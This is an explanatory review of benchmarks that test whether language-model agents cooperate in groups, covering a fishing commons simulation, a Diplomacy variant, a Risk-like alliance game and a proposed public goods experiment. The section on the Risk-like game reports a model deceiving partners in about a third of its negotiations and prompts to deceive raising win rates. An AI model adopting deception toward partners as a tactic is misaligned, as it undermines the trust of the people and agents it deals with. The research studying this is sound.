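At the start of each month, every agent privately decides how many tons to catch. The program carries out all five decisions together and then reveals them. The agents discuss the results freely, and the remaining fish double, up to the limit of 100 tons. If the stock falls below 5 tons, it never recovers. If each agent catches 10 tons, 50 remain and the lake refills. If each catches 12, only 40 remain, and the next month starts with 80. Catching 12 again leaves 20, which grow to 40, enough for only 8 tons each in the third month. If the agents take it all, they end up with 32 tons each, instead of the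 120 they could have had by catching 10 a month for the year.

Piatti and colleagues ran each model five times in this scenario and five times in each of two others with the same arithmetic, one about sheep on a pasture and one about factories polluting a river. GPT-4o did best, sustaining the resource for all 12 months in 8 of 15 runs. Claude 3 Opus did so in 7 runs and GPT-4 Turbo in 6. Eight of the 13 models in the main results never sustained the resource for the full year, and most of those let it collapse in the first month.

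The first harvest comes before the first conversation, so a group that empties the lake at once never gets to talk. When Piatti and colleagues removed discussion for the four models with survival rates above 10 per cent, the agents overused the resource by 22 per cent more. Negotiation made up 54 per cent of utterances in the conversations, and sharing information made up 45 per cent. Only 1 per cent involved agents excusing their own behaviour or punishing someone else's, so the groups that survived did so with very little enforcement.

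Many of the models seem not to have foreseen how their catch would affect the lake, so a low survival rate isn't necessarily a sign of selfishness. When Piatti and colleagues asked models to choose a harvest without any group interaction, the models chose a sustainable amount at most 30 per cent of the time. Scores on that test explained 92 per cent of the variation in how long the models' groups survived.

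The researchers also tried a prompt based on universalization, the moral test of asking what would happen if everybody did the same. The prompt stated the amount beyond which the resource would shrink if everyone took more. Groups survived four months longer on average with this prompt. The prompt may have encouraged moral reasoning, but it also gave the agents the result of a calculation that many of them were getting wrong. A prompt that included the universalization question but not the amount would separate these two effects.

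In one test, four GPT-4o agents spent three months together before a newcomer joined with instructions to maximise its own profit. The survival rate fell from 53.3 to 33.3 per cent, and the average catch nearly halved. In some runs the original members persuaded the newcomer to take less.

### The 2025 reproduction

*Reproducibility Study of "Cooperate or Collapse"* (Curvo, Dragomir and colleagues, 2025) repeated the fishing scenario with three runs per model. GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-4o and DeepSeek-V3 survived the full year in every run. This is consistent with the 53.3 per cent figure, which is an average that includes the two harder scenarios. The other nine models all collapsed within about two months.

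Survival alone doesn't show how well the agents used the lake. GPT-4o's agents averaged 71 tons each over the year, compared with 120 for GPT-4 Turbo's, so their fish stock survived partly because they each caught about 6 tons a month when 10 would have been safe. The universalization sentence made a large difference for GPT-4o mini. Without it, all five agents took 20 tons in the first month and emptied the lake, but with it they took the best possible amount all year.

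Curvo and colleagues then reversed the scenario, so that housemates had to remove rubbish before it made their home unlivable. They describe this version as mathematically equivalent to the fishing one. Of the 11 models they tested in both, 3 survived every run of the fishing scenario and 8 survived every run of the rubbish scenario. Some groups discussed taking turns at the chore, which no group did when fishing. The same model can therefore pass or fail depending on how the scenario is described, much as the wording and layout of a prompt changed cooperation in pairs.

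They also mixed models in the fishing scenario, which gives a rare look at how one weak cooperator affects a group.

| Group | Runs surviving 12 months | Average survival (months) | Average catch per agent (tons) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 DeepSeek-V3 | 100% | 12.0 | 119.4 |
| 4 DeepSeek-V3, 1 GPT-4o mini | 100% | 12.0 | 95.9 |
| 3 DeepSeek-V3, 2 GPT-4o mini | 33% | 6.3 | 43.1 |
| 2 DeepSeek-V3, 3 GPT-4o mini | 0% | 1.0 | 24.0 |
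| 1 DeepSeek-V3, 4 GPT-4o mini | 0% | 1.3 | 23.6 |
| 5 GPT-4 Turbo | 100% | 12.0 | 120.0 |
| 4 GPT-4 Turbo, 1 GPT-4o mini | 0% | 3.7 | 32.3 |

In one conversation, a DeepSeek agent points out that a GPT-4o mini agent has caught more than the others and suggests a limit of 10 tons each. The GPT-4o mini agent, which caught 20 tons, agrees if everyone else does. DeepSeek agents also cut their own catch when the lake's fish stock had to recover.

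DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4 Turbo had almost identical scores in groups of copies, but when four copies were grouped with one overfisher, only the DeepSeek agents could sustain the lake. The GPT-4 Turbo groups probably failed because they kept to 10 tons each after the lake had shrunk, a rule that works among copies but can fail once a single agent breaks it. If one agent takes 20 tons in the first month and everyone takes 10 from then on, the lake starts the next three months at 80, 60 and 20 tons and is empty by the end of the fourth. The agents catch 36 tons each on average. The GPT-4 Turbo groups' actual survival time and average catch were close to these figures.

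### Elected leaders and self-made laws

Two studies from 2026 test whether groups do better when they can govern themselves. In one, *Evaluating Cooperation in LLM Social Groups through Elected Leadership*, agents sharing a resource vote for a policy, and the winning policy guides the harvest and the discussion afterwards. Each agent still chooses its own catch. Groups with elected leaders did better on welfare and survival than groups with fixed leaders or none. The groups most often elected agents whose goal was to maximise the group's reward, so the benefit may have come from who led rather than from voting itself.

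*Can Agents Adapt Their Institutions And Sacrifice Themselves During Collapse?* (Rehm, 2026) goes further by letting agents write binding laws. After each harvest, any of the five agents can propose a law as a short computer program, for example to cap catches or redistribute savings. The software tests the proposal and shows the agents what it would do. A law that wins a majority vote applies from then on. Each agent also needs 7 tons a round, and an agent that can't cover this from its catch or its savings leaves the game permanently.

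Rehm ran eight models from four companies, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and GPT-5.4 Mini, five times in each condition. The full-sized lake can supply 50 tons a round, and the agents need only 35. With this lake, groups that could talk but not make laws got through all 12 rounds without anyone starving in 21 of 40 runs, compared with 30 of 40 for groups that could make laws. The difference has a p-value of 0.035, which rises to 0.211 after correcting for the six comparisons of this kind, so the evidence that laws helped is weak.

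The result without laws is perhaps more informative. Nearly half the groups failed to feed everyone from a lake that could easily have fed them all, even though their models were newer than any that Piatti and colleagues tested. The added need for food makes the two sets of results hard to compare, and the eight models include no flagship model from Anthropic or OpenAI.

When the lake shrank until it could feed only four agents, laws made almost no difference. One run in 40 succeeded with them and none without. Switching on extended reasoning raised this to 11 in 40, as did giving the group a shared reserve of 100 tons. With the reserve, ten of the 11 successful groups kept all five members. With reasoning, all 11 succeeded by reducing their membership, since the score counts a group as intact if nobody starves, even if it has expelled someone. Extended reasoning therefore helped these groups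 survive, but it didn't make them more generous to every member.

Agents proposed many laws to expel a named member and passed 1.6 per cent of them. In a controlled replay of one removal law, 8 per cent of votes favoured the law when the preview named the agent who would be removed immediately, and 55 per cent did when the removal would happen in a later round.

### Unfamiliar partners in the Concordia contest

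GovSim mostly puts a model among copies of itself under one fixed set of rules. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (Smith, Abdulhai and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that tests whether agents can cooperate with strangers in situations their designers haven't seen. Concordia is software for running simulations in ordinary language. A player describes the action it is attempting, and a program called the game master determines what happens and tells the players.

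The contest had five kinds of situation. In one, workers decide each day whether to strike. If enough of them do, the boss raises everyone's wages, but those who keep working still earn that day's pay. In another, village elders negotiate an alliance against raiders and then have to persuade their own villagers to support it. The others involve merchants haggling over prices, friends choosing a pub, and reality-show contestants who talk and then play small games such as the prisoner's dilemma and the stag hunt.

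Smith and colleagues placed each agent in two kinds of population. In resident scenarios, most players were copies of the agent and a minority followed some other strategy, which tested whether the agent's way of cooperating survived disruption. In visitor scenarios, the agent was in the minority and had to work out how the majority cooperated. The background players included unconditional altruists, stubborn players and conditional cooperators. In a few scenarios, the partners offered no real chance to cooperate, which tested whether agents could protect themselves.

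Teams could practise on public scenarios, but the final ranking came from 14 scenarios they hadn't seen. Scores run from 0, the lowest payoff theoretically possible in a scenario, to 1, the highest. The average was 0.426, and only five agents did significantly better than a simple baseline called the rational agent. The score isn't a cooperation rate, because the best response to some partners was not to cooperate.

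Before the contest, the organisers labelled each scenario with the skills they expected it to require. Agents did worse in scenarios that called for persuasion, following conventions, negotiation, coordination or discouraging antisocial behaviour, and each of these labels lowered the expected score by 10 to 20 percentage points. The best agents differed most from the baseline in their skill at persuasion. The weakest agents were poor at discouraging antisocial behaviour, a skill that groups depend on when they can't punish a free-rider individually. Some agents also lost track of their goals or didn't follow the strategy in their own code.

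All 25 teams had to build their agents around the same model, Gemma 2 9B, which was small even at the time. The teams wrote the code that managed its memory, prompts and calculations. The results therefore compare those designs and are weak evidence of how well today's models cooperate. Several participants reported that their agents had scored much higher on the practice scenarios, so the drop may partly reflect overfitting, meaning that the designs were too closely tailored to those scenarios. A model's record in one familiar game may likewise be a poor guide to its behaviour in groups.

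### A Diplomacy without a winner

In the board game Diplomacy, seven players, each controlling a European power, negotiate in private and fight over supply centres, which support their armies and fleets. The first to hold 18 centres wins. Players often form alliances, but every alliance works against other players, because one player can't do better without another doing worse. The seven have nothing to gain by all cooperating, so the game can't measure cooperation across the whole group.

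*Welfare Diplomacy* (Mukobi, Erlebach and colleagues, 2023) changes the victory rule of the board game Diplomacy. The game lasts a fixed number of years, and each winter a player earns one point for every supply centre it holds beyond its number of military units. A country with five centres and five units earns nothing that year, but if it disbands three units, it earns three points. Nobody wins or loses, and each player tries to collect as many points as possible. All seven players can gain by disarming, but a country without an army is easy to invade.

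A proof for a simplified board with at least six players shows that early disarmament can be an equilibrium if the other players jointly punish anyone who rearms. Disarming in the last winter needs no such threat, but it earns almost nothing. The most profitable form of cooperation therefore requires the group to coordinate its punishment, which a pair never has to do.

Mukobi and colleagues measured cooperation among copies of the same model using Nash welfare, which multiplies the players' average yearly points. If six players earn 5 points a year and the seventh earns none, the product is zero, so a group can't score well by sacrificing one member. Games lasted ten years, with three rounds of messages per turn. GPT-4 and Claude 2 scored better than players who moved at random. Several other models, all now long out of date, did no better than the random players.

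A separate test measured how easily the agents could be exploited, which the scores among copies had not shown. One or two players began by behaving like the GPT-4 agents, then switched to a program trained to conquer territory once the others had disarmed to ten units or fewer, or after three years. Later in the game they went back to collecting points. Even a single exploiter profited at the others' expense. The language models kept disarming beside an aggressive neighbour, failed to organise a joint defence, and went on describing the exploiter as peaceful long after it had begun to attack.

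The models would have looked highly cooperative if Mukobi and colleagues had reported only the games between copies of the same model. But they ran only five games per condition, because each game used more than three million tokens. They also tested the exploiters only once in each combination of seats.

### Deals that nobody has to keep

In *Cooperate to Compete*, four players fight over 12 territories in a simplified version of the board game Risk. Each player has a secret objective to control two particular regions, and the first to achieve their objective wins. Once per turn, a player can open a private conversation of up to eight messages with one opponent. The two can agree to share information, to lend troops or not to attack each other, but the rules don't enforce these deals.

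Forty people played 82 games, each with one person against three language models. Models drawn from six versions of Gemini, Grok and GPT then filled all four seats and played from the same starting positions. People won 41.5 per cent of their games. From the same positions, the models won 22.0 per cent on average, while Gemini 3.1 Pro won 44.6 per cent.

The abstract describes people as significantly less reliable partners than the models, but the detailed results support this only for Gemini 3.1 Pro. People kept 65.4 per cent of their agreements and the models together kept 70.2 per cent, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.43). Gemini kept 77.7 per cent, significantly more than people did. But judging by its private reasoning, Gemini sent a deceptive message in 31.2 per cent of its negotiations, compared with 20.2 per cent for the models as a whole.

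In the four-player game, models that couldn't negotiate won 12.3 per cent of the time, compared with 22.2 per cent for unchanged models. Models told to deal with only one opponent won 16.7 per cent of the time, although that drop was not statistically significant. They also kept 77.0 per cent of their agreements, compared with 70.6 per cent for unchanged models. Direct reciprocity may explain this, because these models dealt repeatedly with the same partner.

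Changing the prompt could also make models win more often. Telling them to bargain harder, or to seek more support from opponents, raised the win rate to 30.9 per cent. Telling them to deceive when necessary raised it to 32.7 per cent and cut the share of agreements they kept from 70.6 to 62.2 per cent. The evidence for each increase in win rate is moderate, with p-values between 0.017 and 0.041.

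These gains came at the expense of other players, because each game has only one winner. If all four players adopted the deceptive prompt, their win rates couldn't all rise. *Cooperate to Compete* therefore measures how well a model uses alliances to get ahead, which is close to the opposite of what Welfare Diplomacy was built to measure.

### Negotiations based on position papers

*A Benchmark for Multi-Party Negotiation Games from Real Negotiation Data* (Benac, Ma and colleagues, 2026) studies negotiations that build up through many small deals, as at a climate conference. Players take turns choosing a partner and proposing actions for each of the two to commit to. Accepted commitments are permanent. Each goal requires commitments from particular players, and the players value the goals differently, so an early deal can make a later one easier or impossible. Players receive payoffs only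 at the end.

The "real" part of the data comes from position papers for a climate exercise in which participants role-played countries. GPT-5.2 turned these papers into games by extracting what each party wanted and wanted to avoid, but it didn't play the games. Benac and colleagues tested planning methods and learning algorithms, so the benchmark doesn't yet show anything about whether language models cooperate.

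Benac and colleagues measured how much negotiation added to the total payoff, compared with every player acting alone. Their main result was that no method was best in every type of game. In the five climate games, a method that locked in progress early, in case others did harm later, gained 26.6 points. One that assumed the good outcomes would happen anyway lost 82.7 because it turned down useful deals. The ranking of methods changed with the balance of benefits and harms, so they recommend comparing methods only under the same rules of negotiation.

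### No matched pair

None of these benchmarks has a two-player version that matches its group version in everything except the number of players.

| Benchmark | Players | Rounds | Dialogue | Partners | Main measure | Matched two-player version |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GovSim | 5 | Up to 12 | Open discussion after each harvest | Usually copies; some tests add a newcomer or a second model | Survival, catch, equality | No |
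| GovSim with self-made laws | 5 | Up to 12 | Discussion and votes | Copies | Survival without starvation | No |
| Concordia contest | Varies | Varies | Open conversation | Copies and strangers, in varying proportions | Payoff on a scale from 0 to 1 | No |
| Welfare Diplomacy | 7 | 10 years | Messages before each move | Copies, with up to two exploiters | Nash welfare, exploitability | No |
| Cooperate to Compete | 4 | Until someone wins | Private, one opponent at a time | Six models, and people | Wins, agreements kept | No |
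| Benac and colleagues | 10 in the generated games | Fixed number of turns | Structured offers only | A partner chosen each turn | Total gain from negotiating | No |

Concordia's haggling scenario comes closest to isolating the effect of group size, since it can have two, three or four merchants, but the contest's scenarios also differ in setting and background players. GovSim and *Cooperate to Compete* each tested play with and without talk, and several benchmarks varied the partners. None of the benchmarks isolates the effect of knowing when the game will end. CoopEval, which is not on this list, matches the incentives of a pair and a trio but describes the two games differently.

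Simply removing players wouldn't produce a matched pair. In GovSim's fishing scenario, suppose one agent takes x tons more than its fair share of a full lake. The lake starts the next month 2x tons lower, and to refill it, the group has to catch 2x tons less that month. If N agents share the cut equally, the overfisher gains

x − 2x / N = x(1 − 2 / N).

In a group of five, an agent that increases its catch keeps 60 per cent of the extra, and the others bear most of the loss, whereas in a pair it gains nothing. A pair might therefore do better than a group of five only because its members have less incentive to take more.

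### A controlled test

A public goods game offers a simpler way to compare pairs with groups, because the same rules work for any number of players. Suppose each player has 1 point per round to keep or contribute, and each contributed point returns 0.6 points to every player (a marginal per-capita return of 0.6). With two players, each gets 1.2 points if both contribute and 1 point if neither does. If only one contributes, the contributor gets 0.6 and the free-rider gets 1.6. These payoffs form a prisoner's dilemma, so the same prompt can be used for pairs and larger groups, with only the number of players changed.

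With the return fixed at 0.6, a player always loses a net 0.4 points by contributing one, but grim trigger is easier to sustain in larger groups. A second series of games could keep the grim-trigger threshold at 0.67 by lowering the return as the group grows.

| Players | Threshold if the return stays at 0.6 | Return needed to keep the threshold at 0.67 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.60 |
| 3 | 0.33 | 0.43 |
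| 5 | 0.17 | 0.27 |
| 10 | 0.07 | 0.14 |

If contributions fell with group size only in the second series, the likely cause would be the loss a player takes by contributing, which rises from 0.4 to 0.86 points. If they fell in both series, the number of players itself would be a much better explanation.

The other three differences each need two settings. Players would either keep the same partners or get new ones every round. They would know either that the game lasts exactly ten rounds or that each round has a 90 per cent chance of being followed by another, which gives an average of ten. They would either play in silence or send one public message before each move. Some of the silent games should include an irrelevant sentence in place of the message, since extra text alone changed how some models played in pairs.

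Testing every combination would show the effect of each change alone and how the changes interact. For instance, messages might have little effect on cooperation between two players but a large effect in a group of ten, and an experiment that varied one thing at a time from a two-player baseline would miss that.

Changing partners requires a population larger than the group. Thirty agents can be divided evenly into groups of two, three, five or ten. Two agents who have just played together have a 3 per cent chance of meeting again in the next round if they play in pairs, but a 31 per cent chance in groups of ten. Players should therefore stay anonymous, or the larger groups will have more opportunity for direct reciprocity. Giving players records of their partners' past moves would be a separate experiment.

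Each model would play in groups of its own copies and in groups drawn at random from several models. For the mixed groups, the benchmark should record first-round contributions separately, because players make them before seeing what the others do. Otherwise, a model that reciprocates would appear to cooperate less in large groups just because large groups are more likely to contain a free-rider. Adding one scripted free-rider to some groups would show whether the other players tolerate it, punish it or stop contributing.

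The main measure should be how much each player contributes, rather than whether the whole group succeeds. A survival rate like GovSim's could fall in larger groups even if no model behaved differently, because each extra player adds another chance that someone won't cooperate.

Two checks would help distinguish cooperation from habit. One is to lower the return until contributions shrink the group's total. At a return of 0.45, for example, two players who each start with 1 point and contribute it end up with 0.9 points each. The other is to repeat some of the games with a different layout or unit of payment. The goal given in the prompt should stay the same within each run of the test. Ideally, the whole test would run twice, once with no stated goal and once with an instruction to maximise one's own points.

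The three positions predict different results.

| Change | Cooperation carries over | Adding players breaks cooperation | No stable trait |
|---|---|---|---|
| More players | Small effect; models that contribute most in pairs also do so in groups | Contributions fall, even with the return held at 0.6 | Rankings in pairs don't predict rankings in groups |
| New partners every round | Small effect | Pairs lose more than groups, because they also lose the ability to punish one partner | Effect depends on the model and the wording |
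| Known last round | Contributions hold up, at least until near the end | Pairs fall towards the level of groups | Some models ignore the information |
| Messages | Small effect, since models already contribute | Groups gain more than pairs | Irrelevant text does nearly as much as real messages |
| Mixed groups | Models keep the ranking they had among copies | One free-rider sets off a decline, faster in large groups | The ranking among copies breaks down |
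| Contributing becomes wasteful | Models stop contributing | Models stop contributing | Many carry on |
| New layout or units | Small effect | Small effect | As large as the effect of adding players |

The results could well differ between models. One model might keep its ranking at every group size, while another might cooperate much less when a third player joins. The behavior of another might change more when the prompt uses a bullet list than when the group gains eight players. An average across models would hide these differences, so each model's results should be reported separately.

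With four group sizes and both ways of setting the return, there are 56 combinations, counting pairs once because they are the same in both series. Running each combination 20 times with 30 agents for ten rounds would take 336,000 decisions per model, not counting messages, mixed groups or the checks. Using only pairs and groups of five would reduce this to 144,000, and each prompt would be short. Even this smaller version would provide the matched comparison that existing benchmarks lack.
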